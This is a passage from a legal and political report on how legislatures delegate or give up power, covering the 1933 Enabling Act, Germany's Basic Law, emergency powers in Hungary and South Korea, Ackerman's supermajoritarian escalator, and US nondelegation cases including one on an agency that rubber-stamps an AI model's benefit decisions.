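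### Whether a vote under threat is willing

Abdication, as defined earlier, is a willing act, so the Enabling Act may not qualify. Schneider argues that the deputies were still free to decide, citing the 94 Social Democrats who voted no under at least as much pressure as the others. Their votes prove that deputies could vote no, but not that they all risked as much by doing so. The Social Democrats were already losing their party and could have saved very little by voting yes, while the Centre still had its organisation, newspapers and members' jobs to protect.

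Hitler's threat to go ahead without the Act may have been weaker than it looked. Arnold Brecht, then a senior Prussian official, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, and that they obeyed Hitler because he had been appointed and empowered by law. Hitler himself later said that he had taken the legal route to avoid trouble with the army. If both men were right, the deputies could give Hitler an appearance of legality that he could not easily have gained by force. They seem to have undervalued it because they assumed he would seize power however they voted.

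Parliament therefore gave up its power under duress, which limits what the Act can show about voluntary handovers, such as a ministry giving its casework to a machine. But the deputies also watched each other and gave up their only means of enforcing the promises they received in exchange, and both can happen without armed men in the room.

### What West Germany put beyond any majority

Weimar lawyers had already debated whether the Reichstag could give up so much power. The constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority and named no exceptions. In 1928 the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party a few weeks after the Enabling Act passed, argued that there was an implied limit. An amendment could replace individual rules, he said, but had to preserve the identity of the constitution as a whole. The leading commentator, Gerhard Anschütz, replied that the text contained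 no such limit and that a large enough majority could change anything, including democracy itself. Richard Thoma dismissed Schmitt's theory as wishful thinking. Most lawyers agreed with Anschütz and Thoma, so the content of the Enabling Act was legal by the standards of 1933, even though there were problems with the way it passed.

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, adopted a version of his argument. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making laws, or the principles laid down in Article 1 (human dignity) and Article 20 (democracy, the separation of powers and the rule of law). These protections form a non-transferable core, a set of decisions that their holder cannot lawfully give away, so even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully pass the Enabling Act today.

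A clause like this might not have stopped Hitler. The exclusion of the Communists and at least some of the votes in the Reichsrat were already illegal in 1933, and the judges overlooked both. But Brecht's observation about officials suggests that the clause could still have helped. If the Act had been plainly void, a judge or police officer who wanted to resist would have had the law on his side, and those who obeyed could not have told themselves that they had no choice. A non-transferable core probably helps most at this early stage, while some officials are still undecided.

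The Federal Constitutional Court has read Article 79(3) fairly narrowly. In 1970 it considered an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones in secret, with review by a body chosen by parliament instead of by the courts. The court said that Article 79(3) exists to prevent anyone from abolishing the constitutional order by formally legal means and using an amendment to legalise a totalitarian regime. The majority found that this amendment did not go that far. Three judges dissented and thought it should be struck down.

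Article 80(1) covers ordinary delegation, which a modern state can hardly do without. Parliament may authorise the government to issue regulations, but the statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. On paper, this is more demanding than the American requirement of an intelligible principle. In a 1951 case about merging three south-western states, the Constitutional Court explained that a grant of power is too vague if nobody can foresee when and with what aim the government will use it, or what its regulations might contain. The Enabling Act would fail every part of this test, and the act of October 1923 would probably fail too.

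The court has also had to decide how much power Germany may give to the European Union, although neither article was written mainly with foreign recipients in mind. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, critics of the Lisbon Treaty, which extended the EU's powers, called it a new enabling act. In 2009 the court upheld the treaty but set limits based on Article 79(3). The German parliament must keep politically important decisions, such as those on criminal law, the use of the army, and taxes and spending. It also may not give the EU the power to extend its own powers, a power Hitler had claimed for himself in 1943. The court found that the German law accompanying the treaty gave parliament too little say in later transfers of power, and it held up ratification until parliament had passed a better one.

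## Emergency powers since 1945: who declares and who ends them

West Germany left emergency powers out of the Basic Law until 1968, when it added clauses that made a "state of defence" harder to begin than to end. Two-thirds of the Bundestag, the lower house, must vote for it and the Bundesrat must consent, but a simple majority in both houses can end it. Under Weimar's Article 48, the president acted first and the Reichstag could only object afterwards.

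Democracies differ widely on who may declare an emergency and who may end it. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman surveyed their rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He wrote that the French president can declare and maintain an emergency alone, whereas the Polish president can declare one for ninety days, which the lower house can extend only once, by sixty days.

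Hungary and South Korea have recently used emergency powers under two other arrangements. Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of six years, and martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours.

### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

When Ackerman wrote, Hungary had one of the stricter rules in the region, because a state of emergency required the votes of two-thirds of parliament. The constitution that Viktor Orbán's party passed in 2011 also provided for a "state of danger", which the government could declare alone after a natural disaster or industrial accident. Decrees the government issued under it lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament agreed to extend them.

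Hungary's government declared a state of danger over Covid-19 on 11 March 2020. Its emergency decrees would lapse after fifteen days unless parliament agreed to extend them. On 30 March parliament voted by 137 to 53 for an act that gave this agreement in advance for as long as the state of danger lasted, so ministers no longer had to keep returning for approval. The government decided when the state of danger ended. Parliament could still withdraw its agreement, but Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's alliance held two-thirds of the seats.

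In June parliament replaced this arrangement with a law that let the government declare a "medical crisis" for six months at a time, on the advice of the chief medical officer, and impose restrictions by decree. The state of danger returned in November.

On 24 May 2022, shortly before the pandemic emergency was due to expire, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. Orbán declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. The opposition complained at the time that he wanted to avoid consulting parliament, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026). Parliament extended the emergency several times, and the government issued more than 170 decrees under it.

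Orbán's defeat by Péter Magyar's Tisza party in the election of 12 April 2026 finally ended the state of danger, which expired a month later. Magyar had first asked to extend it to 31 May to give the government time for the necessary legal changes. Instead, parliament passed a law on 9 May that turned the emergency decrees into permanent legislation, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports in *„Ne întoarcem la normalitate.” Noul guvern ungar anunţă încheierea stării de urgenţă* (2026). The decrees therefore stayed in force after the emergency ended, although parliament can amend or repeal them like any other statute.

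Orbán's government introduced an older emergency, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", in 2016, and Magyar's government has extended it to 31 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. Magyar had celebrated the end of government by decree in May, so even a government that objects to its predecessor's emergency powers may want to keep some of them.

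As this report uses the terms, Hungary's parliament delegated its power rather than abdicated it, because voters could still replace the majority that kept renewing the emergency. But recovering that power took years, and it depended on Orbán allowing an election and accepting defeat.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night television address, saying he had to root out "anti-state forces" and counter threats from North Korea. His opponents held a majority in the National Assembly, and the army's first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

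Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building, but many members got past them, some by climbing the fence. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members voted to lift martial law, and nobody voted against. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn.

Article 77 of the constitution made that vote binding. The president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must notify the Assembly without delay and lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. The article also lists what martial law may affect, including warrants, free speech, the executive and the courts. The legislature is not on the list, so Yoon had no lawful power to close it.

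The constitution also requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president declares martial law, but this check failed. Yoon called eleven members to his office, but several later testified that he had simply told them his decision. The courts found that he had violated the rights of nine others by inviting them too late or not at all. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he also falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse, and later destroyed it. A duty to consult evidently does little to restrain a president who can choose whom to consult and needs nobody's consent.

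The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, finding that his decree had no legal grounds and had not followed the required procedure. In January 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to five years in prison for offences that included violating the cabinet's rights and using his bodyguards to block his arrest. An appeals court raised the sentence to seven years in April, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 9 July, 583 days after the declaration, by the count in The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*.

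A life sentence for leading an insurrection and a thirty-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea were still under appeal that month. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* describes the drone flights as an attempt to "manufacture" a crisis before the declaration. Yoon's lawyers say the drones answered balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had sent south. If the drone conviction stands, the courts will have found that Yoon tried to create a crisis in order to use emergency powers. The Romans reduced that temptation by forbidding a consul to name himself dictator.

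### What the rules contributed

South Korea and Hungary had similar emergency rules despite their different outcomes. In both countries the executive declared the emergency and received the power, and parliament could end it. Neither Yoon's martial law nor the Hungarian act of March 2020 had an end date.

South Korea's rules were better in that the president had to obey the Assembly's vote and had no power over the Assembly itself. Hungary's parliament also kept sitting, but its majority wanted the emergency to continue. A parliament's right to meet protects very little if most of its members support the executive, and no emergency clause can prevent them from doing so. Yoon had lost the parliamentary election of April 2024, while Orbán's alliance had won 135 of 199 seats in 2022, enough for a two-thirds majority without other parties' votes.

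Party control did not entirely decide the vote, since 18 of the 190 members who voted to lift martial law came from Yoon's own party. But members had to reach the chamber to vote, and Article 77 requires a majority of all 300 members, or 151 votes, however many are present. If soldiers and police had kept out another 40 of those who voted, the motion would have failed. The Enabling Act had needed a quorum, so the Reichstag first changed its rules to keep opponents from blocking the vote by staying away. In Seoul, absences would have helped the president, because martial law was already in force and the Assembly needed votes to end it.

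The soldiers also held back, breaking into the building but not clearing the chamber. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Article 77 made the members' vote decisive and gave the soldiers a good legal reason not to try harder, but it could not have got the members into the building.

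### Emergencies and democratic decline

Hungary and South Korea cannot show what usually happens in an emergency. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found them 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. By erosion they mean a decline in a country's democratic attributes, which need not end in dictatorship. The 59% is a relative increase, so if the chance of erosion in a normal year were 2 in 100, it would be a little over 3 in 100 under a state of emergency.

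*Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the revised version of the paper, again covers sixty democracies. It explains that an emergency might do this damage because a leader can use it to escape democratic limits while appearing to respect the constitution. That describes Orbán's decrees fairly well.

About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that the more power these provisions give the executive, the more people die in natural disasters of similar severity. This surprised them, because emergency powers are supposed to save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare.

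These correlations cannot establish that emergency powers caused the damage, because countries do not receive their constitutions at random. A weak state with a violent history may both write broad emergency powers into its constitution and handle earthquakes badly. The crisis behind an emergency can also harm democracy directly. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on how terrorist attacks might weaken democracies, tentatively concludes that attacks do less damage through emergency powers than by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics.

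Democratic decline may also come before the emergency. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute date Hungary's rapid move towards autocracy from 2010, ten years before the pandemic act. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this, so they compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and also make it worse.

Declared emergencies are also an incomplete measure of rule by decree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued so many orders on the government's initiative that they amounted to undeclared government by decree. Studies of formal rules, meanwhile, don't show what happens in practice. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) codes the emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. Such a dataset can record South Korea's Article 77, but not whether soldiers will storm the legislature.

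The 59% figure therefore justifies suspicion of a long emergency, but a drafter cannot use it to estimate how much safer a different clause would make the country.

### Ackerman's escalator

To stop emergencies from becoming permanent, Ackerman proposes making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last, an arrangement he calls the supermajoritarian escalator. He rejects an absolute time limit like Poland's because it ends the powers even if the danger continues, which invites governments to break the law.

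The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. After that, the emergency would lapse unless a simple majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

South Africa has a simpler version of Ackerman's scheme. Simple majorities are enough for an initial period, after which each extension of up to three months requires the votes of 60% of the members of the National Assembly. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%) in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. Ackerman's later steps would have prevented this. Assuming that his percentages apply to all seats, those steps would also have affected Orbán's alliance, as the table shows.

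| Majority needed | South Africa, 1999: votes needed (ruling party had 266) | Hungary, 2022: votes needed (ruling alliance had 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 201 | 100 |
| 60% | 240 | 120 |
| 70% | 280, so 14 from other parties | 140, so 5 from other parties |
| 80% | 320, so 54 from other parties | 160, so 25 from other parties |

Under this schedule, Orbán would have needed opposition votes by the end of October 2022 to continue the emergency he declared that May. The emergency actually lasted three and a half years beyond that date.

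Ackerman expects the escalator to change behaviour well before the last step. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes is likely to use its powers more carefully. Legislators who fear looking weak can support the emergency at first and oppose it later. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to documents, because a government might hide its mistakes to win opposition votes. If an emergency lapsed, the majority needed for a new one would fall only gradually, so the government could not simply declare another the next day.

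Hungary also exposes a weakness in the scheme. Two-thirds of its parliament can amend the constitution, and Orbán's alliance had two votes more than that. The alliance could have abolished a 70% requirement before it took effect, just as it widened the grounds for an emergency on the day it declared one. An escalator can constrain a government only if changing the rule is at least as hard as winning the largest majority the rule requires. For the United States, where amending the constitution is nearly impossible, Ackerman proposes enacting much of the scheme as a statute, which a later Congress could repeal.

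### Objections to the escalator

In *The Priority of Morality*, the civil liberties lawyer David Cole (2004) argues that duration is often not the main problem, though he accepts that the escalator might end emergencies on time. After a series of bombings in 1919, the US government rounded up several thousand foreigners in the Palmer Raids, and most of the detentions lasted less than a year. After the attacks of 2001, it detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals and released the vast majority of those caught in the first round-up within several months. Cole argues that the wrong in both cases was that the government locked people up without evidence against them individually. Many such arrests would come in the first weeks, before the escalator required more than a simple majority.

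Cole adds that an emergency power can do harm even if nobody uses it. A 1950 law let the US government detain people it considered dangerous during certain emergencies. The government never invoked it, but the FBI used it to justify political spying, and by 1954 it had a list of 26,174 people to detain. A time limit on emergencies could not have helped the people on the list, because no emergency was ever declared under the law.

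The last step would also let 21% of legislators end an emergency that the other 79% thought necessary. Cole asks what happens if the minority is in denial about the danger. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks governments are more likely to keep emergency powers too long than to lose them too soon. The risk is limited because a majority could still pass ordinary laws against the threat, and would lose only the powers that ordinary law does not allow.

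In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubt that the escalator would produce careful deliberation. They cite research suggesting that groups of like-minded people become more extreme as they deliberate, and that repeated votes and supermajority rules may make this worse. Undecided members could join the growing majority just when the scheme depends on their resistance, since a rule that requires a minority's votes cannot make that minority independent. Tribe and Gudridge admit that nobody can know in advance whether members would do this, but the Centre Party's deputies seem to have followed one another in much this way in 1933.

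Tribe and Gudridge also object that an official category of emergency would tempt politicians to use it. After an attack that killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would dare tell the victims' families that it was not serious enough to count as an emergency. The scheme also leaves open exactly which powers the government would receive. Even if the escalator worked, they note, "hundreds of days is not a short time". If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would be under emergency rule a tenth of the time.

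In his reply, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman conceded that his critics "point to many problems and imponderables". The objection about the first weeks is the hardest to answer, and events in Seoul make it harder. A president who sends soldiers to parliament on the first night is not thinking about a vote two months away. Ackerman's escalator would let the president act alone for a week, whereas Article 77 let the Assembly stop him at once. After that week, however, the escalator would have an advantage over Article 77, because blockading parliament would no longer help the president. His powers would lapse unless the members got in and voted to renew them.

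## The US nondelegation doctrine: how much Congress may hand over

While Ackerman's escalator would limit how long a government may keep a power, the American nondelegation doctrine limits what a legislature may give away at all, even in calm times and by a free vote. Article I of the US Constitution vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress, and judges read this as a ban on passing those powers to anyone else. But Congress has to leave some choices to the people who carry out its laws, and the courts have always struggled to say how many. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan could cite only two statutes that the Supreme Court had struck down for lack of guidance, both in 1935.

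Under the test, Congress must give the recipient an intelligible principle to follow. The principle must make clear what general policy the recipient should pursue and where its power stops, so that the courts and the public can tell whether the recipient has obeyed.

### Filling up the details

The first important case, Wayman v. Southard (1825), concerned a law that let the federal courts alter their own procedural rules, including those for collecting a debt after a creditor had won in court. Chief Justice John Marshall upheld the law. He wrote that Congress could not delegate powers that were "strictly and exclusively legislative", but that it could settle the important matters itself and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn an exact line between the important matters and the details.

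The intelligible principle comes from J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928). A tariff law let the president raise or lower import duties by up to half to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. He raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer sued. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress had told the president to compare production costs and adjust the duty to match the difference. By later standards this was an easy case, since the president had a measurable quantity to guide him and a limit on how far he could change the duty.

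### The two statutes that failed

Both provisions the Court struck down in 1935 belonged to the National Industrial Recovery Act, part of President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan concerned a clause that let the president ban interstate shipment of oil produced beyond state quotas. The subject was narrow, but Congress had not said when he should impose the ban or what it should achieve.

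A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States concerned a Brooklyn poultry business that had broken one of the act's "codes of fair competition". The president could approve such codes for any industry in the country, and trade associations usually drafted them. Congress gave little guidance beyond general aims such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy. The Court held that this left the president with "virtually unfettered" authority over trade and industry.

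### Vague standards that passed

After 1935, the Court accepted much looser instructions. It upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, reasoning that the rest of each statute narrowed the meaning of these phrases.

Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001) concerned the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on air pollution at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court had found that the law contained no principle for deciding how much pollution was too much, but thought the agency could make the law constitutional by interpreting it more narrowly. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, found the law clear enough, because "requisite" meant neither stricter nor looser than necessary. He also rejected the lower court's remedy. If Congress had given away too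 much power, an agency that chose how to limit that power would still be exercising power Congress could not give it.

Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance as the power it delegates grows. It can say very little about which grain stores count as "country elevators", but it must give much more guidance when an agency's rules will affect the entire economy.

The doctrine seemed close to a revival after Gundy v. United States (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general specify how it applied to people convicted before it passed. Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the attorney general to register all of them as soon as feasible, which left him little to decide except timing. Justice Neil Gorsuch found no such requirement in the text and argued for a stricter test, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence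 Thomas joined him. Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wanted to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had not taken part, so a majority for a stricter test looked possible, but six years later both he and Roberts voted with Kagan.

### "Sufficient" as a limit

Consumers' Research concerned a charge on American phone bills. Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it set neither an amount nor a rate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must collect whatever is "sufficient", so every quarter it sets the rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenues. If the rate is 25%, a company that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million.

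The non-profit Consumers' Research challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022. It argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax it lets an agency collect. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three on 27 June 2025.

Kagan's opinion reads "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum on what the FCC may collect. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and he orders 500 pizzas, he has not followed your instructions. But the word limits the FCC only if Congress has also limited what the money is for. Otherwise the agency could design any programme it liked and collect enough to pay for it. Kagan found that limit in the statute, which lets the FCC subsidise only services that are affordable, that a substantial majority of households already buy, and that are essential to education, health or safety.

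She also doubted that a numerical cap would limit the FCC any better. Under the rule that Consumers' Research wanted, Congress could have let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would still have left the agency free to do almost anything.

### Gorsuch's dissent

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the Supreme Court had never let an agency tax people within the country unless Congress had set the rate. He allowed for a possible exception where Congress had capped the total, but this law had no cap either. The rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without a change to the statute, and yearly spending had almost doubled after adjusting for inflation.

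These figures are less damaging than they look. The rate rose partly because the companies' revenue from phone calls shrank. Kagan also pointed out that some programmes were only starting in 1998. Measured from 1999, the yearly charges grew only modestly over 25 years, from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant prices.

Gorsuch is more convincing about the wording. The statute tells the FCC to "consider" the criteria, and since 1997 the agency had taken this to mean that a service need not meet all of them. The majority treated every criterion as mandatory, then upheld the law because that reading limited the agency so strictly. Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the statute and setting the limits on the delegated power itself. Congress has less reason to write limits into a statute if judges will supply them.

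He also defended even an absurdly high cap, arguing that members of Congress would never vote for a $5 trillion tax because they would have to explain it to their voters. A cap can therefore be useful even if it barely restrains the agency, because it shows the public who made the decision.

His broader complaint is that although the Court regularly stops one branch of government from taking another's power, its responses "can only be described as feeble" when Congress gives its own power away.

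### Private recipients

A separate branch of the doctrine covers delegation to private individuals and companies. In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate.

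Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission would approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this version in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins (1940). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the resulting rule is that private bodies may help the government only if an agency has authority over them and supervises their work.

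The FCC relies on a private company to estimate the costs of its subsidy fund. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC rubber-stamped these estimates. Kagan answered that the company's figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was. She conceded that an agency that rarely changes its adviser's figures may not be paying attention. But she said the two may also have settled their differences informally beforehand, or the task may be so narrow that they have little to disagree about. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

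Appeals courts have since disagreed about how to apply the rule to horse racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private corporation that proposes national rules on doping and track safety, investigates violations and imposes fines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse its penalties on appeal. One appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this arrangement gave a private body control of enforcement. A penalty applies at once unless an official suspends it, and the accused may settle to avoid a worse one, so the FTC's review can come too late to help.

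The Sixth Circuit thought the later review sufficient. It added that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to make the Authority ask permission before any enforcement action. The challengers also had a heavier burden than they would have had in a dispute over a single fine, because they had to show that the law would be invalid in every possible application. According to the Congressional Research Service, parties from both cases had asked the Supreme Court for review, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026.

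### A model whose advice officials always adopt

Suppose an agency buys an AI model to assess claims for disability benefits, and its officials approve every recommendation for three years. Under the reasoning in Consumers' Research, this would probably be lawful as long as an official had to approve each decision and was free to refuse. The approval rate alone would not decide the question. The arrangement might still be lawful if the experienced assessors had all left and nobody at the agency could judge a difficult claim without the model. In that case, the agency would have abdicated by the definitions used here, because it would have kept the right to decide but lost the practical ability.

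None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to it is a guess. A court might treat the model as a tool, like a calculator, and find that the agency had delegated nothing. It would have more reason to treat the vendor as the private recipient of delegated power, since the vendor trains the model and may profit from how it is used. If the vendor also worked for insurers who gained when claims failed, the Carter Coal objection to conflicting interests would apply fairly directly.

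The agency might also lack the facts that helped the FCC. The company that estimates the fund's costs applies the FCC's formulas and must ask for guidance whenever a rule is unclear. Deciding how much weight to give a doctor's letter is much less mechanical, and a model doing it may settle an unclear point without anyone knowing.

The timing of the approval could also matter. If the model stopped someone's payments at once and left her to appeal, the Fifth Circuit's objection to late review would count against the agency. The agency would also have trouble defending a rule that made the model's decisions final unless an official objected within two weeks. The FCC has a similar-looking rule, but the Supreme Court accepted it because the agency has already reviewed the figures and published the rate before the fourteen days begin.

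A perfect approval rate could mean that the model is good, that the claims are simple or that the officials have stopped reading. The agency could find out by mixing in some recommendations it knew to be wrong and counting how many its officials rejected, but these rulings do not require it to do so.

### The tariff case and the major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine deals with a different problem, in which the recipient claims more power than Congress clearly gave. Courts applying it presume that Congress has not given the executive a power of great economic and political importance unless the statute clearly grants it. Between 2021 and 2023, the Supreme Court relied on this kind of reasoning to block a national ban on evictions, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.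 In each case, the government could point to words in an existing statute that might have covered the action.

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other things. President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He raised the rate on most Chinese goods twice in about a week, bringing the total to 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

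The Court held, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. Roberts wrote that the act lists many powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

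Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He wrote that no president had used the act to impose a tariff in the act's nearly fifty years, and that Congress delegates its tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. One such law caps the duty at 15% and its duration at 150 days. The government wanted an exception for emergencies, but Roberts refused, citing an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

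Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case without the doctrine. Six justices supported the holding, but only three used the doctrine to reach it, so the case adds rather little to the doctrine's authority. Gorsuch argued that Kagan was in effect applying the doctrine, since she too stressed how large and unprecedented the claimed power was. Kavanaugh dissented, with Thomas and Alito. He accepted the doctrine but thought the act was clear enough to satisfy it, and he would not have applied it to foreign affairs anyway.

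Even the doctrine's supporters disagree about why it is justified. Barrett compared Congress to a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Barrett thinks common sense is enough to explain why the babysitter exceeds her instructions if she takes them to an amusement park for two days. Gorsuch later replied that the trip would be fun, and that the other parent could have taken the children on the same instruction. In his view, the babysitter needs clearer permission because she is using someone else's authority.

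Gorsuch found the same rule in old cases about private agents. In 1841, for example, an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. Gorsuch sees such rules as protecting the principal, and thinks Congress needs that protection more than a mine owner does because it is so hard for Congress to take back a power it has lost.

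The doctrine does not stop a principal from clearly giving up its power. In his Consumers' Research dissent, Gorsuch asked what would happen if Congress, tired of the hard work of legislating, gave up its power in unmistakable terms. He answered that no rule for interpreting statutes could prevent it.

### Disputes over the doctrine's basis

Mortenson and Bagley deny that the founders objected to delegation, and much of their evidence comes from what the early Congresses did. Kavanaugh lists several similar statutes in his separate opinion in Consumers' Research. In 1790, Congress let three officials grant patents for any invention they considered "sufficiently useful and important". In 1794, it let the president ban ships from leaving port whenever he thought public safety required it. Gorsuch replied that such laws mostly concerned foreign affairs, or matters such as patents and pensions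 that did not involve traditionally legislative functions, and that the embargo power applied only while Congress was away.

Wurman's evidence for a nondelegation rule includes a 1791 debate about whether the president should choose mail routes. Some members objected that this would give away the House's power, and Congress then listed the routes itself. The debate shows that the objection was familiar, but it is weaker evidence that a majority thought the proposal unconstitutional, because members may just have wanted to choose which towns got a post road. The early record seems to rule out a strict ban on delegation, but not a rule against extreme cases.

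Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the doctrine altogether in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002). They argue that Congress exercises legislative power when it passes a statute authorising an agency to make rules, and that the agency executes the statute by making them. On this view, Congress would transfer legislative power only if it let someone else vote on bills or enact statutes. This test depends heavily on whether a measure is called a statute or a regulation. The Enabling Act of 1933 would fail because it let the German cabinet enact laws, but a statute that let a president issue binding regulations on any subject would apparently pass, although citizens might notice little difference.

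In *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), Keith Whittington and Jason Iuliano examined more than two thousand state and federal nondelegation challenges from before 1940 and found that challengers had rarely won in any period. Their finding contradicts the usual account, in which the courts enforced the doctrine until they gave in to Roosevelt in the late 1930s. Strict enforcement would therefore be largely new, rather than a return to earlier practice.

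David Froomkin argues that the doctrine should guard mainly against grants of power to the president rather than to agencies. This fits the 1935 cases, since both provisions gave power to Roosevelt personally. Kavanaugh worries more about independent agencies, because voters can remove a president but not an agency head whom even the president cannot dismiss. The Court reconsidered that protection from dismissal in Trump v. Slaughter. Kavanaugh has the better case if accountability to voters matters most, but Froomkin does if the aim is to let Congress take the power back, because a president can veto a bill that would do so and an agency cannot.

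### A rule that judges enforced in one year

The Court's record seems unlikely to mean that the doctrine restrains Congress well, because a drafter can usually satisfy the test with a phrase such as "in the public interest" and a few lines stating the law's purpose. Germany's Article 80 at least specifies what the drafter must write down, namely the content, purpose and scope of the power.

Even the victories of 1935 had modest effects. The Recovery Act was due to expire three weeks after Schechter anyway. Within seven weeks of Panama Refining, Congress itself banned the oil shipments. That ruling did not stop the government from regulating oil, but it made Congress take the decision it had left to the president. Congress responded similarly to Carter Coal, by putting a public commission above the producers.

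Scalia explained the judges' reluctance in a 1989 dissent. He argued that every statute leaves some judgement to the people who apply it, so the dispute is always over how much is too much, and judges are poorly placed to overrule Congress on a question of degree. He still thought there was a limit, since members of Congress could not "vote all power to the President and adjourn". An American version of the Enabling Act would probably fail even the present test. But the Court has never had to stop such a law, and doing so would mean defying a president and a Congress that both wanted it.

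Enforcement also depends on outsiders, because a Congress that has willingly given up a power has no reason to sue. The challenges in these cases came from an importer, a poultry business, a convicted offender and a consumer group. They could bring them because the delegated power had cost them money or threatened their liberty. If a handover makes a service cheaper and harms nobody in particular, there may be no one to challenge it.

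Judges have been much more willing to rule that a recipient of delegated power has misread the grant than to rule that Congress may not make it. They can do the former without faulting Congress, and Congress can correct them if they are wrong. Such rulings are useful against a recipient who gradually stretches an old grant, but they would not stop Congress from explicitly giving the president unlimited power over tariffs.

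## The legislative veto and INS v. Chadha: why power is easier to grant than to take back

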